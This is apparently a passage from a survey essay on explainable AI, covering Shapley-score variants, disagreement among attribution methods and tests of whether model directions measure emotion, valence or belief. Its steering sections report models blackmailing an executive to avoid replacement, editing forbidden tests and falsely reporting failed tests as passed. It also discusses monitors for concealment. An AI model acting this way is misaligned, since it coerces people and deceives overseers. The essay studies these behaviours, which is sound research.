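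The example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which uses the average output of ½ as the baseline, so its scores are half of those here. The second result is consistent with the dummy axiom, even though $f$ does not depend on $x_2$. As *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) explains, the axioms apply to the game $v$, not to the model $f$. In the observational game, player 2 has a positive value on its own.

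*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another option, which is to work out how the other features would change in the world if someone set the known ones. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, then setting $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its baseline, and the scores are $(1,0)$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. All of these scores satisfy Shapley's axioms, so his derivation determines how to divide the credit only after we've decided what it means for a feature to be absent.

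### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version. They treat the model as a system whose inputs cause its output, regardless of how the real-world quantities those inputs represent affect one another. To find an input's effect on the output, they argue, we should set that input without changing the others. In the example, changing $x_2$ doesn't change the output, so $x_2$ should score zero.

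Rozenfeld goes further and calls the observational version fundamentally flawed. He shows that, for two features, its scores are the average of the scores under two causal accounts, one in which $x_1$ drives $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ drives $x_1$. In the example, those scores are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. He concludes that the method treats correlation as causation. This is a good objection to reading the scores causally, but it doesn't apply if we only want to know how much each feature reveals about the output.

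Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the observational version. One of their arguments is that the same behaviour should get the same explanation. Compare $f=x_1$ with $g=x_2$, which gives the same output on every input that ever occurs:

| Version of SHAP | Scores for $f=x_1$ | Scores for $g=x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
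| Observational | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

This makes interventional scores easy to manipulate. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The average interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the observational scores of the two networks were similar.

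Their other argument is that interventional SHAP creates impossible inputs by mixing data points. Rozenfeld himself gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. Frye and colleagues built artificial data with 20 features in which an outlier was a point whose first five features disagreed with the rest. Their models detected every outlier, but interventional SHAP didn't rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with more noise. Mixing two ordinary points often creates a new outlier, which distorts the averages. Observational SHAP made far fewer mistakes.

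Observational scores also have problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that computing them requires another model of how the features are related. The scores can also be nonzero for a feature that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, without using body mass index. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index a nonzero score, because body mass index correlates with features such as waist size.

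Chen and colleagues also offer an experiment for each side. For loans, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when they chose the features by interventional scores. But this result was guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score equals the change in the model's output from setting that feature to its average.

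The other, more informative experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model fitted to this data was a linear model of a kind that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had ignored. A biologist looking for candidates to test would want those genes to get credit, but an engineer debugging the model would not.

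So which version is the right measure of importance depends on the question. In the two-feature example, a technician who wants to know which sensor can safely fail needs $(1,0)$. An analyst who has lost one of the readings and wants to know whether the other is enough to predict the output needs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly argues that the best explanation depends on who is asking and why, and uses decision theory to choose the comparison cases. In practice, the choice is often a software default. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for models built from decision trees, default to the interventional version.

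### When attribution methods disagree

An argument by convergence would require different attribution methods to give similar answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top-ranked features, their order and the signs of their scores.

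Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets:

- *Criminal records, seven features.* They compared the methods' rankings for a neural network's predictions. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions, which means that one method tended to rank features low when the other ranked them high.
- *News articles.* They took the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.
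- *Photographs.* LIME and a sampling version of SHAP scored whole regions of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

(The remaining dataset, on loan applicants, showed stronger disagreement than the criminal records.)

Some of the disagreement follows a pattern. On the criminal records, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. For example, the gradient of $f=x_1+10x_2$ at the input $(100,1)$ is $(1,10)$, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy inputs, gives the same result. The gradient times the input is $(100,10)$, as is the result of Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The two pairs rank the features in opposite orders, but all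 four methods are correct, because the first pair measures how steeply the output rises with each feature and the second measures how much of the output each feature accounts for.

A single method can even give different scores for the same input if the baseline changes. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$ the scores are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and with the baseline $(1,0)$ they are $(0,1)$, since only $x_2$ differs from that baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also uses simulations to study how the choice of baseline and the way people display the scores lead to misinterpretation.

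An attribution method could still have an interpretation despite these results. The mean and the median of a skewed set of incomes also disagree, and statisticians can say what each is for. But someone defending an attribution method can't appeal to its agreement with other methods, and has to say what question it answers. Few of the data scientists could do so. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

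Agreement would also be weak evidence by itself. LIME and SHAP may have agreed on photographs because both work by hiding regions of the image. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of a model's training objective. If developers train a model until two methods agree on it, the methods' agreement is a result of the training and not evidence about what importance means.

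### Why trust is too broad

"Why Should I Trust You?" introduced LIME as a way to decide whether to trust a model. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic could formalise a concept as broad as trust or understanding.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to trust a model that reads X-rays. It may want to know how often the model is wrong, whether it fails on images from portable scanners, whether it does worse for some groups of patients, and whether anyone could tamper with an image to change the result. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. We would need weights to combine them into one number, and a regulator and a radiologist would reasonably choose different ones, because the meaning of "trust" doesn't determine which weights are right.

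Narrower concepts often already have statistics. Bordt and colleagues advise using a fairness measure to find out whether a model is fair, rather than inferring it from attribution scores. The census experiment supports this advice, since the attribution score for sex fell to zero while the predictions hardly changed. Attribution may still help an engineer find out *why* a model is unfair.

### What benchmarks can supply

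Researchers often compare attribution methods on benchmarks such as pixel flipping. Bordt and colleagues accept that benchmarks show how the methods behave, but argue that benchmarks generally can't provide an interpretation of the methods. Similarly, nobody would choose between the mean and the median by testing which scores better on a collection of sample distributions.

A benchmark contains its own definition of importance, so whoever designs one has already taken a side in the dispute over absent features. Suppose the model is $f=x_1$ and the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical. If we delete a feature by overwriting it with 0, deleting $x_1$ changes the output and deleting $x_2$ doesn't, so the scores $(1,0)$ do best. Some benchmarks instead delete a feature by retraining the model without it. The new model can use the remaining feature, so it loses no accuracy whichever one we delete.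 By this test the two features are equally dispensable, and $(1,0)$ looks wrong.

We could instead test explanations on people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley scores using 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. Every version used the same screen layout, so only the scores differed. No version was best on all the standard metrics, and good results on those metrics didn't predict which explanations the analysts found clear or useful. No version made the analysts' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the analysts more confident.

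However, Bordt and colleagues' comparison with the mean and the median goes a little too far. A benchmark can establish what a high score predicts, as clinical studies do for biomarkers, if it measures an outcome people already care about on cases like the ones they will meet. This argument by consequences would support that prediction without showing that the score captures importance in general.

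### Usefulness for a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), Guo, Ustun and Hullman ask how much a score improves a decision, rather than what the score means. They require researchers to state the possible actions, the unknown fact that the outcome depends on, and the value $u(a,s)$ of taking action $a$ when the fact is $s$.

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should always skip the biopsy, which is worth 0.5 on average. If the X-ray settled the matter, a perfect reader would average $0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5=0.7$. The difference of 0.2 is the most that anyone could gain from the X-ray. In general it is

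$$\Delta=\mathbb E_X\Big[\max_a\mathbb E[u(a,s)\mid X]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb E[u(a,s)],$$

where $X$ is everything the decision-maker can observe about the case.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction cannot help an ideal decision-maker, because it contains no new information about the case. Such an explanation can help only people who don't already make full use of the features and the prediction. Researchers should therefore check how much there is to gain, and then how much of that gain people already achieve without the explanation, before testing it in an experiment.

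They reanalysed two earlier studies in this way. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did badly without help. Highlighting words according to LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Their unaided judgments already contained most of what the explanations could have told them, and the explanations changed accuracy by at most 2 points in either direction.

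The method works for internal statistics too. Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one with toxic comments in its data and one without, and asked a larger language model to tell from sparse autoencoder items which kind it was looking at. Showing it five items raised its accuracy by 4 points. An ideal decision-maker would have needed only three, so the larger model was leaving information unused. (No people took part, so we don't know whether the items would help a human auditor.)

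This is a good criterion for adopting a tool, but it has a clear weakness as a test of whether a statistic captures a concept. In the hotel experiment, highlighting words *at random* also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges for random and LIME highlighting overlap. Random highlights can't measure which words were important, so they may have helped simply by making people read more carefully.

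A decision can also be worth explaining for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the comments on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader noted that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to rely on a black box, however accurate it is. Another imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender had made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might then approve the loan, which would be a worse decision by the bank's measure. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should value explanations that reveal a badly specified goal.

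### Explanations like those people give

Researchers who want a machine's explanations to resemble human ones can appeal to everyday experience. When a colleague makes a surprising choice, we ask why, and a sentence or two is usually enough. If models could explain themselves the same way, people wouldn't need training in statistics to question them.

Bordt and colleagues reply that the similarity is superficial. A list of SHAP scores is the result of averaging a function over many altered inputs, even if it looks like a list of someone's reasons. They expect most such statistics to be useful mainly to experts, as p-values are. The fraud study shows the risk of translating the scores into reasons in ordinary language, since analysts who saw the translations became more confident without becoming more accurate. Bordt and colleagues agree, however, that research should start from questions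 people ask, and they point out that understanding a counterfactual explanation takes no special knowledge.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, gives a more exact version of the human-centred view, one that doesn't require a model to sound like a person. It calls a model interpretable to a user if running the model and translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same answer as translating the input into those terms and letting the user work it out. This is testable, at least for small models, although a full check on images of 100 black-or-white pixels would cover $2^{100}$ inputs. A problem with the definition is that any function is interpretable given a suitable translation and user, just as any algorithm matches any network that solves the same task if we allow every alignment map.

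*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, instead starts from three premises about what makes a model "interpretable": each concept has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, the output depends only on those concepts, and the model combines them only in ways that the user can follow. From these, the researchers derive constraints that they can measure or build into a model. They do not claim that these are the only possible premises. Different users may need different ones, which would lead to a different but equally consistent theory, as changing Euclid's postulates leads to a different geometry.

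## Testing whether an internal direction measures emotion, valence or belief

Psychologists often measure things that nobody can define exactly. An anxiety questionnaire has a precise scoring rule, but anxiety has no formula, so psychologists need evidence that the score measures anxiety. Researchers who find a direction in a model's activations and call it "fear" or "truth" need the same kind of evidence for that label.

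### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measure as the concept it is named after rather than as a plausible alternative. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to judge it. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that a measure should agree with other measures of the same concept and not with measures of different concepts.

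Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, apply these ideas to directions inside language models, using four kinds of evidence. For a direction named "fear", they would work like this:

| Evidence | What the label predicts | A result against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | High readings for fear, however the text conveys it | The direction responds to fear in stories but not in dialogues |
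| Discriminant | No response to things that merely accompany fear | A calm safety manual about fires gets equally high readings |
| Nomological | Readings relate to other quantities as a theory of fear predicts | Readings stay the same as a threat gets closer |
| Causal | The model's ordinary reaction to threats depends on the direction | Removing the direction leaves that reaction unchanged |

*Nomological* means relating to laws, which here are the regularities that connect a concept to other things. When a measure fails a nomological test, either the measure or the theory behind the prediction could be wrong.

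### The 171 emotion vectors

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of emotion directions in the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 12 stories per topic for each word, on 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

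They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}.$$

Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the stories share, such as being fiction.

The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ along which those activations varied, taking enough of them to explain half the variance. They subtracted the part of each vector that lay along these directions:

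$$v_e\;\leftarrow\;v_e-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k.$$

The main findings were the same with or without this step. The step can only remove things that vary among neutral dialogues. If stories about desperate people nearly always describe someone running out of options, the "desperate" vector will partly represent running out of options, and this step won't remove that.

The next experiment tested whether the vectors responded only to keywords. In the test message, a user says they feel great after taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose to 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening, raised the reading on the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although the rest of the message was identical and still cheerful. So the vector responds to the meaning of the message. But the higher dose makes the situation both more dangerous and more frightening, so we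 can't tell from this test which of the two the vector represents.

The 171 vectors also differ roughly along the two dimensions psychologists often use to describe emotions, *valence* (how positive or negative they are) and *arousal* (how intense they are). The direction along which the vectors differ most correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81, and the next correlated with arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, since simple word embeddings might show a similar structure.

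### Preferences and behaviour

If the vectors work like emotions, the model should prefer activities that activate the pleasant ones. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's rating correlated with its reading on the "blissful" vector at 0.71 and on the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

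They then steered with each of 35 vectors while the model read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed that vector's original correlation with preference ($r=0.85$). This is good evidence that the vectors influence choices, but a vector that represented how desirable an activity is would produce the same pattern.

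Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, an AI assistant learns that a company executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of the activations, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector lowered the rate to 0%. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the vector strongly subtracted and about 70% with it strongly added.

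Valence alone can't explain these results, because adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. The effects also weren't always proportional to the amount added. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the assistant reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it.

### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has *functional emotions*. They define these as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people influenced by an emotion and that work through internal representations of emotion concepts. They say this doesn't imply the model feels anything.

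Two findings limit the comparison with people. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, so a high reading on "sad" doesn't show that the assistant is the one who is sad. The vectors also follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news usually stays sad for a while.

The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but sometimes hid it or talked about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so chance accuracy was 6.7%, and its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training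 dialogues. Without this second test, the 83% accuracy could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a lasting emotional state. The model might still track a character's mood in another way, for example by retrieving it from earlier parts of the conversation when it becomes relevant.

### Replications in other models

The valence result has replicated well. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model not trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The correlation with human valence ratings was 0.72. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models.

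The evidence for arousal is weaker. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, and so doesn't count it as replicated. In experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, the correlation depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 with one model's stories but never exceeded 0.21 with the other's, whichever model was reading. So the results partly reflect the stories rather than how a model represents arousal.

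Hollowell also measured the vectors before the first layer, where each token has the same vector in every context. The correlation there was already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. The input accounts for part of the result, as with the null models for probes.

Details of the method can matter more than the choice of model. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) extracted vectors for 21 emotions in the same way from six families of models. In five of them, the pattern of similarities between emotions was alike, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between models. Jeong also tested a different method, which records activations while the model writes. When eight details of that method were changed, agreement between the two versions on the same model fell to about 0.02 or 0.03. A replication could therefore fail because it used a different layer, prompt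 or number of samples.

Experiments with images provide similar evidence. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) derived emotion vectors from pictures and added them to the activations of models that process both images and text. Adding a vector made a model more likely to name the matching emotion and, on average, less likely to name the other five.

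### Emotion or situation?

People usually describe desperate situations in desperate language, so a vector derived from stories might represent the situation instead of the emotion. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the published results fit both explanations. In the situational explanation, a model that has run out of honest options does what usually happens next in stories about that situation, and the "desperate" vector's activation rises only because the vector overlaps with the model's representation of having no options.

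Peiris draws on an experiment in Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for negative emotions made the model stop and think before taking destructive actions, but so did a vector for a "perfectionist" personality, which isn't an emotion. Both kinds of vector might work by making the model treat the situation as one that calls for care.

Another of Peiris's examples is weaker. The model failed to prove an unprovable statement, settled on a trivial trick, and presented an incorrect proof while its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with wrong answers, and relieved when they find a way out of a task, so both interpretations predict this result.

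Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors on episodes where the model concealed what it was doing. If the vectors' activations barely change while sparse autoencoder features for concealment are active, monitoring the emotion vectors would miss that kind of misbehaviour.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, compared the two readings more directly. They derived a "task going badly" direction from 1,774 stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, with instructions to avoid emotional words. They then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests and told it not to edit the tests. It edited them anyway in 97% of runs. Here is how often it cheated after they subtracted the same amount of various directions:

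| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Random | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task going badly | 39% |

Subtracting "task going badly" reduced cheating more than subtracting desperation did, which supports Peiris's suspicion that "desperate" is partly a stand-in for something else. The researchers also split the direction into a part that combinations of 53 emotion vectors could reproduce and the remainder. Subtracting the emotional part alone reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder reduced it only to 70%. This suggests that emotion matters, but the evidence is ambiguous because the 53 emotion vectors also come from stories and may represent situations as well as emotions. The experiment shows that "desperation" is too narrow a label for what causes the cheating,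 but doesn't settle whether the broader cause is emotional.

The results also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, readings were as high when the model failed without cheating as when it cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, steering reduced cheating on the coding task but had no effect on a business task where the rules about copying were ambiguous.

When the researchers doubled the amount of "task going badly" that they subtracted, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. The model no longer recognised failure, but someone who looked only at the cheating rate would think it had become calmer about failure.

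### The psychologists' objection

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors represent emotion *concepts* rather than functional emotions. They argue that emotions both interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and reorganise how that person thinks. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action. They find no such reorganisation in Claude, where the vectors change what the model writes in the same way as any other feature of the context.

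They also question whether we should expect an emotion to have a consistent "fear" vector. A review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found that particular emotions didn't correspond to consistent activity in distinct brain regions. They think a direction that is the same every time looks more like the meaning of a word than an emotion.

It is reasonable to require reorganisation, and nothing about language models rules it out in advance. A model's attention depends on its activations, so researchers could steer with the "afraid" direction and measure whether attention concentrates on threats. Other experiments have already changed how a model approaches a task. Negative emotion vectors made Claude Mythos Preview deliberate more, and adding the "task going badly" direction made Qwen give up on honest fixes sooner. But nobody has shown that these changes last or occur together as they do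 in a frightened person.

### A good–bad direction in a maze

Li and colleagues tested a simpler label, valence. Earlier researchers found that training models on mazes strengthens directions related to reward, and called the result a "functional welfare axis". If such a direction measures the valence of what has happened, people might use it to judge whether a model is doing well or badly. So Li and colleagues tested whether its readings depend only on the outcome.

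A language model makes 15 moves through an 11-by-11 maze described in text. At some point, an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, a message three turns earlier announces which it will be. After the wind, a receipt states the change in the model's score, either as a number or as a sentence. Every model could report with 100% accuracy whether its score had gone up or down.

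The direction is the average activation after good outcomes minus the average after bad ones. To see how well it separates the two, the researchers used the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen good outcome gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When they fitted a direction in one condition and used it in another, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing survived:

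$$\text{retained}=\frac{\text{AUROC in the new condition}-0.5}{\text{AUROC in the original condition}-0.5}.$$

For Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on numeric receipts had an AUROC of 0.670 on numeric receipts and 0.648 on verbal ones. Chance is 0.5, so the direction retained $0.148/0.170\approx0.87$ of its above-chance AUROC on verbal receipts.

| Model | Numeric receipts | Same direction, verbal receipts | Retained | Announced | Same direction, unannounced | Retained |
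|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.670 | 0.648 | 0.87 | 0.830 | 0.580 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.692 | 0.667 | 0.87 | 0.827 | 0.598 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.579 | 0.626 | 1.61 | 0.751 | 0.584 | 0.34 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.97 | 0.886 | 0.711 | 0.55 |

Changing the wording made little difference, which is convergent evidence for the label. (Gemma's 1.61 means little, because its original AUROC was close to guessing.) But the label fails the discriminant test, because directions fitted on announced outcomes lost much of their advantage on unannounced ones, even though the numeric receipt was the same in both cases.

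Part of the explanation for Qwen3-4B is that unannounced outcomes are harder to detect, since even a direction fitted on them reached only 0.670. This can't explain the result for GPT-oss-20B, where a direction fitted on unannounced outcomes reached 0.942 and the one fitted on announced outcomes reached only 0.711.

To find out what the readings depended on, Li and colleagues edited recorded runs of Qwen3-4B that had no receipt. Let $D_0$ be the average gap between good and bad readings before an edit and $D_e$ the gap afterwards. The *flipped fraction* is $1-D_e/D_0$, which is 0 if the gap is unchanged, 1 if it disappears and 2 if it fully reverses. Swapping the good and bad announcements gave a flipped fraction of 1.09 one turn after the wind, so the gap disappeared and slightly reversed. Swapping the sentences about where the wind had carried the model gave 0.18. This comparison is a little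 unfair, since those sentences contained only coordinates and only the announcement identified the tile as good or bad. The edits show that the reading depends on a remembered announcement, but not that an announcement would outweigh an explicit receipt.

### Steering without dependence

Steering and removal gave different results in the maze. Adding the direction to Qwen3-4B's activations, in the amount that a bad announcement naturally causes, changed 3.8% of its moves. Adding random directions changed at most 1%, so the direction can influence behaviour.

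The announcements themselves had a much larger effect, changing about 41% of moves when the news was bad and 24% when it was good. If this effect worked through the direction, removing the direction should have made the model respond more similarly to good and bad news. But moves differed between good and bad announcements 31.3% of the time before removal and 30.3% of the time after. The model hardly relied on the direction, at least at the place where the researchers removed it. It might have recovered the information from earlier tokens, which they did not modify.

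This gap matters for the emotion experiments. Subtracting a fixed amount of "desperate" can push the activations well below their natural level, so the drop in blackmail shows that the vector can control the behaviour, but not how much of the original 22% blackmail rate was due to it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that their effective doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before the model cheated.

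### What reinforcement learning changed

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on mazes by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good moves, and repeated their tests.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retained across wordings | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Retained across histories | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Flipped fraction, announcements swapped | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Direction's share in predicting future score | 3% | 38% |
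| Reduction in the announcement effect after removal | 2% | 19% |

The fourth row is a nomological test. A direction that measures value should help predict how many points are still to come, beyond what position, surprise and the number of turns already reveal. Before training it hardly did, and afterwards it accounted for over a third of what the researchers could predict. The last row, which comes from removing the direction at three layers, shows that the trained model also relied on it more. (A second training run with different settings raised the fourth figure only to about 9%, so the size of the change depends on how the training is done.)

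These results support calling the direction "value-related". It separates gains from losses in different wordings, and after training it helps predict future score and affects how the model responds to news. The evidence is weaker for the original model. The gap between good and bad readings grew as the announced wind approached, as expected if the direction tracks anticipated value, but the gap shrank in Gemma.

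These experiments don't support calling the direction "the valence of the outcome". If it measured how good the outcome was, two runs with the same outcome would give the same reading, however the model found out. The readings differed, and training reduced the difference without removing it. Anyone using such a direction to monitor a model's welfare could mistake a change in what the model was told beforehand for a change in what happened to it.

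### Conditions for belief

If a language model has something like beliefs, we'd like to read them directly instead of relying on its answers. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to produce its output. They give four conditions that a representation can satisfy to varying degrees.

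*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where we'd expect the model to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and false beliefs wouldn't explain it. But on any usable set of test sentences, other properties correlate with truth, such as "true and easy to check online". In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after further training on other negated sentences.

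*Coherence* requires the beliefs to fit together, so that a model which strongly believes a sentence also strongly disbelieves its negation and gives the same verdict on a paraphrase. We can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used this idea to train a probe without labels. If the probe gives a sentence the probability $p$ and its negation the probability $q$, the training minimises

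$$(p+q-1)^2+\min(p,q)^2,$$

which is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. But *any* property that holds for exactly one sentence in each pair also gives zero. "Most Westerners believe this" comes close to being such a property, so a coherent probe could be tracking popular opinion. This probe also turned out to be fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased the sentences.

*Uniformity* requires the same representation to work for different subjects. Without it, we couldn't read a model's beliefs on topics where we don't already know the answer. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true statements about cities from false ones could change when the statements were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. They also regard the condition as partly practical, so a more complicated scheme could count as uniform if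 researchers learned to predict where a model represents different kinds of sentence.

*Use* requires the representation to play the role of a belief in producing the model's output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by editing activations along their truth directions, and could make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa. This is the strongest result for truth probes, but the model's task was to judge whether statements were true, and a belief should matter for other tasks as well. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If we edit its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends the newspaper, we have better evidence of a belief. Such tests are hard to design for long tasks because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals, so an honest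 model and a deceptive one could share beliefs and write opposite things.

By these standards, the truth probes of 2022 to 2024 found information about truth, and in some cases the model used that information. But they found no single representation that worked across both negated statements and different subjects.

### Representation and world models

Jacqueline Harding developed her conditions for grammatical properties, but they apply to representations in general. For a pattern of activations to represent whether a noun is plural, it should carry *information* about the noun's number, and the model should *use* it, for instance to choose between "is" and "are". It should also allow *misrepresentation*, so that editing the pattern for "people" to singular makes the model wrongly write "people is". Herrmann and Levinstein don't need a separate condition for this, since anything that marks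 sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

Some researchers make the broader claim that a model has a *world model*. Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg proposed a definition in 2025. Roughly, a network has a world model if it computes its output using a representation of the process that generated its data, and a simple probe can read that representation. For example, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves would have to work out the position on the board and use it to make the prediction. They also require that the representation isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. This rules out cases like the film reviews, where a random network preserved enough of the words for a probe to detect sentiment.

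### Two readings of a partial pass

None of the directions in this section passed every test. One explanation is that their labels are wrong. The "desperate" direction may represent having no good options, the "valence" direction a mixture of reward and memory, and the "truth" direction whatever distinguished the sentences in one dataset. If so, it makes sense to choose a narrower label, as Li and colleagues did with "value-related".

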